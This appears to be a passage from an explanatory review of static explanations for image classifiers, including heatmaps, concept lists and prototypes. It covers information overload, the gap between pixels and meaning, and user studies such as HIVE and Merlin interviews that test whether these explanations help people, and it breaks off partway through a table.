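# Information overload and the gap between pixels and meaning in static explanations of image models

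## What static explanations of image models show

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label for its subject, such as a bird species or a car model. Modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn to link pictures to labels from thousands of examples, without anyone writing down the rules. The output doesn't include reasons for the label, so researchers have built methods that produce explanations. In this field, an explanation is an extra output that indicates which features of the photograph contributed to the label. It is usually a fixed picture or list, and users in several studies report that it contains too much information at once or that they cannot tell what the highlighted parts represent.

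*A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) divides a classifier into a backbone, which turns pixels into features, and a head, which turns features into one score per label. The classifier's answer is the label with the highest score. In a convolutional network, a widely used type, the features form a stack of coarse grids, called channels, covering the photograph. A high number in a cell means that some pattern the network has learned, perhaps a patch of red or a curved edge, occurs at about that place.

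A classifier trained on Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), a dataset of 200 bird species, might correctly label a photo of a male cardinal on a branch. The bird is red, with a pointed crest, a black mask and a thick orange bill. Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023) point out in *Help Me Help the AI* that much of the research on explaining image models uses CUB. Birds suit this research because two species may differ in one small part, and because people's knowledge of birds ranges from none to professional.

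### Heatmaps

A heatmap, also called a saliency map, colours the photograph by how much each region counted towards the answer. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a well-known way to compute one for convolutional networks, called Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping (Grad-CAM). The method works without retraining or changing the network.

The calculation starts from the score for one label, here the cardinal score, written *y*. For every cell of every channel, the method computes a gradient: how fast *y* would rise if the number in that cell rose slightly. Averaging the gradients over all *Z* cells of channel *k* gives that channel a single weight:

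$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

Here *A* with the index *k* is the channel's grid of numbers. The method then adds the grids together, each multiplied by its weight, and replaces every negative result with zero:

$$\text{heatmap} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

Suppose a toy network has two channels on a two-by-two grid (all numbers are invented). The four gradients for channel 1 are 0.6, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, so its weight is their average, 0.4. The gradients for channel 2 average −0.2, so its weight is −0.2.

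| Part of the photo | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Weighted sum | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left: head | 5 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Top right: leaves | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Bottom left: body | 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Bottom right: branch | 0 | 4 | −0.8 | 0 |

On the map, the head is red, the body and leaves are faint, and the branch is blank. Selvaraju and colleagues discard the negative values to keep only the evidence that raises the chosen score, since regions with negative values probably belong to another category. When they skipped this step, the maps sometimes spread beyond the object.

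Real grids are larger, though still coarse. In VGG and AlexNet, two older networks, the last convolutional layer has 14 by 14 cells. Software stretches those 196 values over the whole photograph, which produces smooth blobs but adds no detail.

A heatmap can look sensible and still misrepresent the network. Selvaraju and colleagues tested the faithfulness of Grad-CAM heatmaps, meaning how well they reflect what drove the model's answer, by masking patches of 2,510 images and measuring how much the score changed. The rank correlation between those changes and the Grad-CAM values was 0.254, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This is low, though higher than the correlations for the methods they compared it with, such as Guided Backpropagation (0.168).

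### Concept-based explanations

A concept-based explanation swaps the picture for words. It lists named features, each with a score for or against the answer. Panigrahi (2025), in *How Do You Take Your Ice Cream?*, gives the example of a score of +2.7 for "yellow crown" when the model's answer is "bobolink". In the common linear version, the total for a label *c* is a weighted sum:

$$S_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{c,k}\, z_k$$

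The value *z* is 1 if concept *k* is in the photo and 0 if it is not, *w* is the weight of that concept for that label, and *b* is a constant, which can be zero.

With invented weights and no constant, the list for the cardinal might be red crest +2.1, black mask +1.6, thick orange bill +0.9 and long tail −0.3, for a total of 4.3. "White wing bars" has a weight of −1.2 but adds nothing because this bird has none. The same sum for the summer tanager, another red bird, might be 1.9, mostly because it has no crest.

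The weights are set for each label, so they are the same for every cardinal photo. The explanations for two cardinal photos differ only in which concepts are present. To describe a single image, *Interactivity x Explainability* (Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues, 2025) therefore crossed out the absent concepts. It also used bars instead of numbers, which earlier users had disliked.

Two lists of concepts that look identical can relate to a model's prediction in different ways, and the screen may not show users which kind they have been given. Wan and colleagues describe concept bottleneck models, which first predict the concepts and then compute the label from them, so the list is a step in the calculation. They also describe ELUDE, which fits a separate linear classifier on concept labels to imitate an already trained network. Its list describes the imitation, so the list's faithfulness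 depends on how well the imitation matches the original network.

### Prototype-based explanations

A prototype-based explanation shows matches between regions of the new photo and patches from training photos. The best-known model of this type is ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues introduced in *This Looks Like That* (2018). Unlike Grad-CAM, ProtoPNet is itself a classifier, and it uses these matches to classify the photo.

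For CUB, ProtoPNet resizes each photo to 224 by 224 pixels and reduces it to a grid of 7 by 7 cells. A list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers describes each cell. A prototype is a list of the same length. The network holds 10 prototypes per species, so 2,000 in all, and compares each one with every cell of the photo. It turns the distance between the two lists into a similarity and keeps the best match:

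$$s_j = \max_{z}\ \log\frac{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2+1}{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2+\varepsilon}$$

Here *z* runs over the cells, *p* is the prototype, and ε is a small constant that keeps the result finite when a match is exact. With ε at 0.0001, a squared distance of 1 gives a similarity of about 0.7, and a squared distance of 0.01 gives 4.6. The network then multiplies each similarity by a learned weight and adds the results to get the score for the species.

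Suppose three of the ten cardinal prototypes are a head, a breast and a tail, with similarities of 4.6, 3.3 and 1.6 and weights of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8 (these numbers are also invented). Multiplying each similarity by its weight gives contributions of 5.5, 3.3 and 1.3, about 10.1 in total, and the other seven prototypes add theirs. For the head prototype, the user sees a box around the head in the new photo, a patch from a training photo showing another cardinal's head, and the number 4.6. The other prototypes follow in the same format. In a real example from Chen and colleagues, a red-bellied woodpecker matched a head prototype with a similarity of 6.499 and a wing prototype with 4.392. For their test photo of a cardinal, the three nearest prototypes were all cardinal heads, which suggests that ten prototypes may not give ten different reasons.

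The patches are real photographs because of how the network is trained. Chen and colleagues first adjust the network so that the cells of a cardinal photo lie close to cardinal prototypes and far from those of other species. They then replace each prototype with the nearest cell from a training photo of the same species. They proved that, under certain conditions, moving the prototypes a small enough distance leaves confident correct answers unchanged. Last, they tune the final weights, pushing those that link a species to other species' prototypes towards zero. This minimizes arguments such as "it is a cardinal because it lacks a tanager's wing". Accuracy on CUB fell by at most 3.5 percentage points compared with the same network without prototypes.

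A review of such models, *This looks like what?* (2025), lists the reasons researchers call ProtoPNet interpretable by design: its last layer is a simple linear sum, the sum uses only the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. Anyone can confirm the sum by reading the network's code. Whether a patch is meaningful depends on what people see in it and whether that matches what the network measured. Chen and colleagues themselves found prototypes that mostly matched background, and offered a way to prune them automatically.

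### Who uses explanations, and for what

Selvaraju and colleagues argued that the purpose of an explanation depends on how well the model performs compared with people. When the model is much weaker, explanations help researchers find its faults. When it performs about as well, explanations help users decide how far to trust it. When it performs better, explanations could help teach people.

Developers mostly want explanations to reveal a model's faults. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search engine, but it reached only 82% accuracy on a test set. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The team then checked the training pictures and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of pictures per class the same, accuracy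 rose to 90%. A coarse heatmap was enough here because anyone can recognise a face in the highlighted area. The developers could also look at many images and retrain the model, and few other users can do either.

Clinicians typically need an explanation of the individual diagnosis, according to Wan and colleagues. In earlier research reviewed by Kim and colleagues, clinicians presented with hypothetical risk-prediction models wanted to know which features a model used so that they could make sense of its output. Those who tried a prototype system for cancer diagnosis also asked about its general capabilities and limitations, which a heatmap of a single scan cannot show.

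Lay users want help with whatever they were doing when they opened the app. The birdwatchers Kim and colleagues interviewed about Merlin, a bird identification app, hoped to learn when to trust its answers, how to recognise birds themselves and how to take photos that would help the app identify birds. Explanations could already serve to teach many of these people, because a classifier that can name 200 species can identify more birds than they can.

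### What makes an explanation static, and three complaints

A static explanation is shown once in a fixed form, and the user cannot adjust or question it. An interactive explanation changes its content or display in response to what the user does. The difference is in the presentation and depends little on the underlying method. Grad-CAM can produce a heatmap for any label, so a birdwatcher who wonders why the answer was not "summer tanager" could in principle see a second map for that label. A static page shows only the cardinal map. Its designer has also chosen the colour scale, how many concepts to list and which prototype matches to show, so the developer, the ornithologist and the beginner all see the same explanation.

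Most explanation methods for image models produce static output. Panigrahi and colleagues sorted the problems reported in earlier work into three groups while preparing a user study of interactive alternatives. Their grouping is useful, though it draws on a mixed set of studies.

**Information overload** occurs when an explanation holds more than its user can take in and use. For heatmaps, the complaint is that people want the extremes and find the colours in between distracting. Panigrahi and colleagues cite three papers for this, none of them about explanations of a model. *Visual span and other parameters for the generation of heatmaps* (Blignaut, 2010) comes from eye-tracking research, where a heatmap shows where people looked. Bojko, whose *Informative or Misleading?* (2009) is not one of the three, had already warned that field that many heatmaps omit information readers need to interpret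 them. Xia and Wilson (2018) deal with instructors viewing heatmaps of how students engage with lecture videos. In *A user study of different gameplay visualizations* (Kriglstein, Wallner and Pohl, 2014), 29 players used heatmaps of video games mainly to spot hot spots and got more out of clustered displays when they had to compare variables. This finding probably carries over to how people read colours. It is weaker evidence about how they understand a classifier, because players already know what happens at a hot spot and would not have to work out what a red blob means, as a birdwatcher would.

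Panigrahi and colleagues cite two sources on concept lists, the Merlin interviews and a 2023 paper by Ramaswamy and colleagues on concept-based explanations. In both, users felt overwhelmed by the number of items. Such a list often has as many entries as its source dataset has labels, and the Broden dataset has 1,197. For prototypes, Panigrahi and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Been Kim and colleagues on explaining by example to support the point that a good explanation of a model can require many image regions.

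**The semantic-pixel gap** is the difficulty of connecting image regions with the objects, attributes or concepts they stand for, in either direction. In the cardinal example, the heatmap's red blob over the head could stand for the crest, the mask, the bill or the colour. The concept list includes "black mask" but doesn't show where the mask is, so a beginner has to find it unaided. The prototype match marks one place in each of two photos, and the user has to work out what they have in common. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledged the problem in their own method, Grad-CAM. They wrote that it easily found the cat in their example, but that at the heatmap's resolution it was unclear why the network's answer was "tiger cat" in particular.

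For this second complaint, Panigrahi and colleagues cite Ramaswamy and colleagues on users who could not find the named concepts in the images, and both Blignaut and the Merlin interviews on users who could not make out what a highlighted region contained. The name resembles an older term, "semantic gap", which researchers in image retrieval, who build systems that search picture collections, were already using around 2000. The usual definition comes from *Content-Based Image Retrieval at the End of the Early Years*, a review of 200 references by Smeulders, Worring and colleagues, which describes the gap as the mismatch between what a program can extract from visual data and what the same data mean to a particular user in a particular situation. When a person searched for a cardinal, for example, the program had to find one using colour, texture and shape. With explanations, the classifier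 supplies the word "cardinal", and the person, rather than the program, must get from coloured pixels to a meaning.

**Limited exploration** means that users lack the tools to probe an explanation and deepen their understanding. This complaint has the least support of the three, with a single citation to interviews with 20 Merlin users, who wanted to know which regions were important and why. Their request is still reasonable, and none of the three forms meets it for the cardinal. A Grad-CAM weight describes how a slight change in one channel would affect the score. A birdwatcher is more likely to ask what the answer would have been if the crest were brown, which requires changing the crest and running the classifier again.

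## Testing whether people can use a static explanation

Information overload and the semantic-pixel gap are problems people have with explanations, so designers need to test a new explanation with people to find out whether it avoids them. Most researchers skip this step. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Smith and colleagues, 2025) identified 18,254 papers on explaining AI models, of which only 128, or 0.7%, reported a study with human participants. A keyword search will miss some studies, but even if the true number were ten times higher, more than nine in ten papers would have no such test.

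Existing studies mostly ask participants what they think of an explanation, whether the model's answer is right, or what the model will answer. Good results on one of these questions don't guarantee good results on the others. A birdwatcher may like the heatmap of the cardinal and believe the label because of it, but still be unable to predict what the classifier would call the next red bird.

### Asking for opinions

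For example, Kim and colleagues interviewed 20 Merlin users in July and August 2022. Each user looked at three real identifications by the app: a correct one, a mistake that experienced birders also make, and a mistake that no person would make. Each identification came with four explanations: a heatmap, a concept list, a set of prototype matches, and a set of similar training photos. The interviewers introduced the explanations one at a time in random order.

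Some users found the heatmaps intuitive or attractive, but half of the 20 called them too coarse or uninformative. Users often said the map was "just highlighting the bird", and one asked, "Yes it's important, but why was it important?" Most users liked the concept lists because birders teach each other to identify birds this way, but four found the lists overwhelming and another could not tell whether a score of 1.7 was good. Prototypes were the most popular. Fourteen of the 20 users named them among their favourites, often because a box on the photo shows where to look without requiring any vocabulary.

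Five users described even this favourite as cluttered or hard to see, and three said some of its prototypes were ambiguous. One of those three had to study both patches to work out which feature they were supposed to share.

Interviews are a good way to collect reasons like these, which a designer can act on. Users pointed out that "long beak" is too general for a birder, who would want terms such as "wingbar". But people may not use what they say they want. For every question about the app's AI in a survey during the same interviews, most or all of the 20 participants said they knew the answer or were curious to know it. When the interviewers asked how much effort they would make to find out, ten said they would not go far out of their way.

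A second weakness is that the explanations were mock-ups, which Kim and colleagues designed themselves because they had no access to Merlin's model. One participant, who like the others knew the explanations were mock-ups, looked at the heatmap for a marsh wren that Merlin had called a house wren. The participant said it helped to show how the mistake came about, because it did not highlight the areas that separate the two species, such as the marsh wren's white eyebrow. This is a sensible reading of the heatmap, but the heatmap had no connection to Merlin's calculation. An interview therefore can't distinguish a faithful explanation from one that merely looks right.

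Rating scales are quicker than interviews but have the same weakness. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with computer vision experience rated heatmaps from three versions of a network. One of the two statements they rated was "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification." A high rating is desirable only if the classification is correct, which the rating alone can't show. The raters were also more like developers than birdwatchers.

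Ratings are more useful when participants judge each step of reading an explanation separately. *LLEXICORP* (2025) uses explanations that pair a named concept with a highlighted area. Participants separately judged the visual pattern, the highlighted area, whether the concept was plausibly present, and whether the explanation was useful. Agreement on the highlighted areas was only 61%. When participants accepted both the pattern and the area, they called the explanation useful 89% of the time. The weak point was therefore the link between the concept and the highlighted area, which a single question about usefulness would not have revealed.

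People can also find a picture easy to read and still read it wrongly. In *SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026), 19 people thought aloud while they identified facial expressions from photos, heatmaps and several kinds of line drawing. They generally found heatmaps unhelpful without the photo underneath. One participant praised a simple outline drawing as concise and easy to interpret, while another saw a happy face in an outline when the face in the photo looked surprised.

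### Asking for verdicts on the model's answers

Researchers can test whether an explanation helps people catch mistakes by showing them a mix of right and wrong answers and counting how many of each they believe. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) developed a standard version of this test in *HIVE* (Human Interpretability of Visual Explanations). The first author, Sunnie Kim, later led the Merlin interviews. The team ran 19 studies with 50 participants each, 950 in total, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

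The studies covered Grad-CAM, ProtoPNet, BagNet and ProtoTree. BagNet is a classifier that adds up evidence from small regions of the photo and displays that evidence as a heatmap. ProtoTree sends the photo through a decision tree and checks at each branch whether a particular prototype is present.

In the agreement task, the participant sees a photo with one explanation and judges whether the model's prediction is correct. Kim and colleagues hid the name of the predicted species so that participants had to rely on the explanation rather than their knowledge of birds. The table shows how often participants believed the prediction on CUB. The last column, the difference between the other two, best indicates whether the explanation helped.

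| Method | Believed when right | Believed when wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 points |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 points |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 points |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 points |

With Grad-CAM, participants believed two thirds of the wrong predictions, almost as many as the right ones. To see what this would mean for an app, it helps to use a measure from *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), which concerns text answers from language models:

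$$\text{false trust} = \frac{\text{wrong answers that the user judged correct}}{\text{all answers that the user judged correct}}$$

Suppose that a bird classifier correctly identifies the birds in 90 of 100 photos, and its users behave like the participants in the Grad-CAM study. They would believe 65.2 of the 90 right answers and 6.7 of the 10 wrong ones, so 9.3% of the answers they believed would be wrong. If they ignored the heatmaps and believed every answer, 10% would be wrong. The heatmaps would lower that share by less than one percentage point, and users would reject about 25 correct identifications.

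Kim and colleagues interpret the HIVE results as confirmation bias, meaning that people who are given an explanation tend to believe the prediction it supports. Two of the Merlin users had the same worry, and one feared that people would "double down on the incorrect identification". The interpretation is plausible, but HIVE included no group without explanations, so it can't show that the explanations increased belief. The team left this group out because, with the species names hidden, its members would have had no relevant information, but their answers would still have shown how often people say "correct" by default. The figures could look much the same if participants simply assume that software is usually right. The studies do show that the explanations gave people little help in separating wrong answers from right ones.

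HIVE's main test, the distinction task, makes it harder for participants to accept every explanation. They see four explanations of the same photo, each for a different species, and try to choose the correct one. Guessing would give 25%. With Grad-CAM on CUB, participants scored 71.2% on photos the model had classified correctly and 26.4% on photos it had misclassified. On correctly classified photos, they scored 54.5% with ProtoPNet, 45.6% with BagNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree.

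The display only partly explains the drop to 26.4%. If a classifier mistakes a cardinal for a summer tanager, it has found more evidence for the tanager, so a faithful heatmap for "summer tanager" may well look more convincing than one for "cardinal". Kim and colleagues also asked participants which species the model had chosen. On the model's mistakes, Grad-CAM users got this right 53.6% of the time, about twice their score for the true species. They could often identify the model's choice but had little evidence that it was wrong.

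A large test without human participants also suggests that heatmaps contain little information about errors. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, examined 303,768 decisions by each of two chest X-ray classifiers. They measured how strongly each heatmap concentrated on a chosen region of the chest and added this measure to an error detector based on the model's confidence. This never raised the detector's area under the curve by more than 0.011, on a scale from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect detection. People may notice things in a heatmap that the concentration measure leaves out. Still, the result favours displaying the app's confidence, a simpler aid that eight Merlin users had requested before they saw any mock-ups.

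Some features of HIVE limit how well its results apply to a real app. Birdwatchers using an app see the name of the species, usually before anything else. They also know more about birds than most crowd workers do and have a reason to care about the answer. The prototype explanations were simpler than the originals, because people in pilot studies had found the full versions overwhelming. For ProtoPNet, the team removed most of the technical detail. The ProtoTree model for CUB has 511 decision nodes and up to ten steps per photo, but participants only had to judge the last two. They would probably have scored lower with the original explanations.

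Later studies have built on this design. Ramaswamy and colleagues used it to test how many concepts people can handle. *EPIC* (2025) adds prototype explanations to classifiers that are already trained. Its participants tended to accept correct predictions but had trouble recognising incorrect ones, both on CUB and on ImageNet, a large dataset of everyday objects and animals. Participants in *ProDG* (2026) chose between an explanation based on the classes the model favoured and one based on random classes. They did better than chance on ImageNet, but a random class is much easier to rule out than the close competitors in HIVE.

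*Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) reports the most informative of the newer tests, a pilot with 33 people. Everyone did both HIVE tasks on CUB with four methods: Grad-CAM, the part-based classifiers ProtoViT and PDiscoFormer, and the team's own IsoPartFormer. IsoPartFormer computes the evidence for each part of the bird from that part's pixels alone or, when it credits a pair of parts, from the pixels of those two. This makes it unusually faithful. The rank correlation between a part's stated contribution and the effect of removing that part was 0.94, compared with at most 0.34 for the other part-based methods.

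| Method | Correct species chosen from four | Balanced accuracy when judging one prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 40.4% | 64.6% |
| ProtoViT | 39.4% | 54.7% |
| PDiscoFormer | 25.3% | 50.8% |
| IsoPartFormer | 43.4% | 53.4% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on right and wrong predictions, so guessing gives 50%. IsoPartFormer's small lead over Grad-CAM in choosing the species was not statistically significant, and its users were barely better than chance at judging single predictions. The gain in faithfulness did not make mistakes easier to spot. Participants were most likely to believe PDiscoFormer's wrong predictions, accepting 76% of them.

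With Grad-CAM, however, they accepted only 43% of wrong predictions, compared with 67% in HIVE. The sample was small, with 99 responses per method and task, and the two studies had different participants and possibly different classifiers. Neither percentage should be taken as a fixed property of Grad-CAM, so anyone who plans to use it would have to measure the rate with their own model and users.

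None of these tests isolates the effect of an explanation, which requires comparing a model's answer alone with the same answer plus the explanation. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of prototype methods in medical imaging, describes a study by Nicolson and colleagues that made this comparison. Ten clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images, first unaided, then with the predictions of a model based on ProtoPNet, and then with both its predictions and its explanations. The predictions cut their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. The explanations produced no significant further improvement, even though they came last, when the clinicians had practiced most. Ten people are too few to rule out a modest benefit. According to the survey, this was the only study of its kind with clinicians.

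### Asking people to predict the model

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict what it will do with a new image. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) used this idea to test six heatmap methods with 1,150 participants, also from Mechanical Turk. Unlike the HIVE team, they did not simplify any explanations, arguing that complexity is part of what an evaluation should measure.

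A participant first studies five images, each with the model's answer and a heatmap, and then predicts the model's answers for seven new images that have no heatmap. Leaving the heatmaps out of the test matters, because a map could otherwise give away the answer without teaching the participant anything. The procedure runs three times, so participants have studied 5, 10 and finally 15 images. A comparison group sees the same images and answers but never any heatmaps. The measure is the ratio of the two groups' accuracies:

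$$\text{Utility-}K=\frac{P\big(\psi^{(K)}(x)=f(x)\big)}{P\big(\psi^{(0)}(x)=f(x)\big)}$$

Here *f*(*x*) is the model's answer for a new image *x*, ψ with index *K* is the prediction of someone who studied *K* images with explanations, and ψ with index 0 is the prediction of someone who studied the same images without the explanations. A value of 1 means the explanations made no difference.

In the first experiment, the model distinguished huskies from wolves but relied on the background, such as snow or grass. Colin and colleagues chose images so that the model was wrong half the time. A participant who simply named the animal in the picture would therefore predict the model correctly in only 50% of cases. The results for Grad-CAM were:

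| Images studied | With Grad-CAM | Without heatmaps | Utility-K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77.6% | 55.7% | 1.39 |
| 10 | 85.7% | 66.2% | 1.29 |
| 15 | 84.1% | 62.9% | 1.34 |

The average is about 1.34, the best result of any method in the study. Heatmaps suit this problem well, because once participants have seen the map highlight the snow a few times and the animal hardly at all, they have little left to work out.

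The second experiment used leaves from two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape. Grad-CAM scored 1.10 overall, not significantly better than no explanation. Three methods that assign a value to each pixel did significantly better than no explanation, scoring between 1.11 and 1.13. The model seemed to use veins and leaf edges, and Colin and colleagues suspect that Grad-CAM's grid is too coarse to pick these out. One of the three successful methods, a plain map of gradients, had been among the weakest for the huskies, so a method's success on one task is poor evidence for its success on another.

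In the third experiment, the model often confused two species in ImageNet, the red fox and the kit fox. None of the six methods did significantly better than no explanation. The differences between groups were small enough to be chance, so Grad-CAM's score of 0.90 doesn't show that it did harm.

These scores are not directly comparable across experiments, because the highest possible ratio depends on how well people do without help. For the leaves, the comparison group was right 70 to 79% of the time, so perfect predictions would have given a ratio of about 1.33. For the huskies, the maximum was about 1.63. Grad-CAM therefore achieved a little over half of the possible gain for the huskies and just under a third for the leaves. Its advantage on the leaves also shrank each round, from 1.17 to 1.05, as the comparison group learned from the examples alone.

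Colin and colleagues then investigated why heatmaps fail. They first considered faithfulness, which they measured by deleting the pixels that a map ranks highest and recording how far the model's score falls. More faithful maps were no more useful to people, and the relationship may even have been slightly negative. The HIVE studies had a similar result with a different kind of automatic measure. How well a Grad-CAM heatmap located the object had almost no correlation with how much participants believed the prediction.

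Simpler maps tended to be more useful, with complexity measured roughly by the size of the compressed image file. The link was strong in one experiment but weak overall, and the fox heatmaps were not noticeably more complex than the others.

The best predictor of how much the heatmaps helped was how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. The more alike they were, the less the heatmaps helped, and for the foxes they were very alike with every method. A heatmap can show that the model used the ears, but not whether pointed or rounded ears count towards "red fox". Users need that information when both animals have ears in the same place. This is the semantic-pixel gap, and here it measurably reduced how much the heatmaps helped.

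The result rests on only three tasks, which also differed in other ways. Changing one property at a time would give stronger evidence. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) does this for faithfulness, although it uses time-series charts instead of photos, and a simulated classifier. Each participant sees heatmaps that overlap with the true basis of the classification by 100, 85, 70 or 55%, and then predicts the classifier's answers.

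Colin and colleagues also included a control that deserves wider use, a group whose heatmaps had nothing to do with the model and only marked visually striking areas. If heatmaps had helped simply by making people pay more attention, this group would have improved too, but its scores were 0.95, 1.02 and 0.94.

One drawback of prediction tests is that few users need to predict what a model will do. Prediction is useful to a developer looking for a hidden rule such as "snow means wolf", but a birdwatcher with one photo and one answer wants to know whether that answer is right. The experiments also tested careful readers under simple conditions. They offered only two possible labels, while a bird app has to choose among hundreds, and Colin and colleagues excluded everyone who failed a practice session, a quiz or an attention check.

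Later studies have varied the test. *VisionLogic* (2025) also has a learning phase with explanations, a test phase without them and a control group. Tomczyk and colleagues left the explanations visible and counted how often people picked the species the model had chosen. This measures how well people read the display, not whether they learned a rule. People matched the model's choice most often with IsoPartFormer, at 51.5%, compared with 38.4% for Grad-CAM. *ConSim* (2025) replaces the participants with language models, which makes testing cheaper but can't show whether a person would feel overloaded.

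Zhang and colleagues tested how quickly people understand an explanation. They showed 176 participants pictures of faces for 33 to 167 milliseconds and compared the expressions people reported with the model's labels. Within that range, longer viewing times improved results for photos and every type of drawing, but not for heatmaps. In a preliminary study with 80 people, extending the time from 167 to 500 milliseconds had made no significant difference. The heatmaps appeared without the photo, so this was a harsher test than normal use. Still, the results suggest that people's difficulty with heatmaps is not due to a lack of viewing time.

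### When people like an explanation that does not help them

People's opinions of an explanation don't reliably predict how well they can use it, so designers still need to test performance. The Merlin users preferred prototypes to heatmaps by a wide margin. But in HIVE's distinction task, people did better with Grad-CAM heatmaps than with ProtoPNet's prototypes, by 71.2% to 54.5% on correctly classified photos. In the agreement task, people were better at separating right predictions from wrong ones with prototypes. No single ranking of the two forms fits all three results, though the comparison is imperfect because the Merlin users judged mock-ups and HIVE's crowd workers used simplified versions of real explanations.

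In HIVE, Kim and colleagues also asked participants to rate their own understanding of the method three times, on a scale where 3 meant fair and 4 meant good. The average was 3.7 after the introduction and 3.8 after the task, then fell to 3.5 once participants had seen their scores. Several said they had done worse than they expected, and nobody reported doing better. Most surveys collect ratings before giving this feedback, so they probably overestimate how well people understand an explanation.

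Participants still wanted explanations, even though the explanations had mostly failed to help them find errors. They said they would prefer a model without explanations only if it were more accurate, by an average of 6.2% for low-risk uses such as identifying birds and 10.9% for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars. They were therefore willing to give up more accuracy where errors would do more harm. Some may have had other reasons for wanting explanations, such as holding someone accountable after an accident. But a company that relied on this preference could end up with a product that people like better even though it makes more mistakes.

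Designing the study and its interface and finding suitable participants are bigger obstacles to better tests than money. HIVE's distinction study of Grad-CAM cost $70 for 50 participants, and Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one method on one task at about $50. For a bird app, suitable participants would be birdwatchers. They would all see the species name as usual, and one group would also see the explanation. The team should count how often users believe a wrong answer and how often they reject a right one, which *Believing without Seeing* (2025) calls over-reliance and under-reliance.

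A study also needs enough responses to detect an improvement. Suppose that users believe 67% of wrong answers without an explanation, and the team hopes to reduce this to 57% with one. By the standard formula, the team needs about 365 verdicts on wrong answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. It needs more if each person gives several verdicts, because one person's verdicts tend to be similar. Most of the studies described here were too small to detect an improvement of that size.

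## Choosing how much an explanation shows

People can attend to only a few things at once, so the amount an explanation shows is one of the first things to test. Nielsen's *Cognitive Load Is a Budget, Not an Enemy* traces the best-known estimates of this limit. The psychologist George Miller put the capacity of short-term memory at about seven items in 1956, and Nelson Cowan's 2001 reanalysis of the evidence lowered the estimate to about four.

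Psychologists call these items chunks, because one item can bundle several pieces of information. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the letters CIAFBINSA, which are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. Similarly, an experienced birdwatcher may see a crest, a mask and a thick bill as one chunk, a cardinal's head, while a beginner has to keep track of three features. The same explanation could therefore overload one user and not another.

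Cognitive load is the mental effort that a task demands. John Sweller developed cognitive load theory in the late 1980s, and Laws of UX's *Cognitive Load* describes two kinds of load. Intrinsic load is the effort of absorbing information that matters for the user's goal, such as whether a bird has a crest. Extraneous load is effort that doesn't help the user, such as working out an unlabelled colour scale. A designer should cut extraneous load first, since this removes nothing the user needs.

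A screen can show more than four or seven items, because users can look back at a list without memorising it. Memory matters more when they have to combine items, such as when they weigh six concepts in favour of "cardinal" against five in favour of "summer tanager". Only experiments can show how many items people can use in such a task.

### What explanations contain

Many explanation methods draw on far more than a handful of concepts. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) counted the concepts several of them use. NetDissect and Net2Vec, which attach concept names to parts of a network, choose from all 1,197 concepts in the Broden dataset. IBD, which breaks a prediction down into concepts, draws on 660 of these. Concept Bottleneck uses 112 concepts for the birds in CUB.

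These totals are higher than what a user would see for one photo, because a method can choose from 1,197 concepts and display five. But the selected lists can also be long, as in an example from Ramaswamy and colleagues where the explanation for the answer "bedroom" has 37 concepts, from bed (+4.2) to flower (−0.1).

Prototype-based explanations have fewer entries, but each entry has more parts. According to Kim and colleagues, each of ProtoPNet's 10 prototypes for a species comes with its source image, a heatmap of the match, a similarity score and a weight. Counting the prototypes themselves, a user has 50 items to look at for one species, and 100 when comparing the cardinal with the summer tanager. A ProtoTree explanation covers at most ten of the tree's 511 decision nodes.

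### A study of 8, 16 and 32 concepts

Ramaswamy and colleagues ran the main experiment on how many concepts people can handle. They recruited 125 people on Mechanical Turk, most of whom knew little about machine learning. The model classified photos of indoor and outdoor scenes, such as shops and hotel rooms.

For each photo, participants marked each of 8, 16 or 32 concepts as present or absent. The screen also showed explanations for four possible answers, with scores that updated as participants marked the concepts. They then chose the answer they thought the model had given. The model could recognise 365 kinds of scene, but the team limited the choice to four so that the difficulty would come from the explanation. A fourth group saw ten example photos for each answer instead of concepts.

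The team used only photos for which the correct concepts gave the model's answer the highest score, so anyone who marked every concept correctly would arrive at the right answer. The 8-concept, 16-concept and example-photo groups had 25 people each, and each person judged ten photos. The 32-concept group had 50 people, who judged five photos each because judging ten had proved too long and overwhelming.

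| Explanation | Present concepts recognised | Model's answer predicted | Median time per photo | Time per concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s | 2.2 s |
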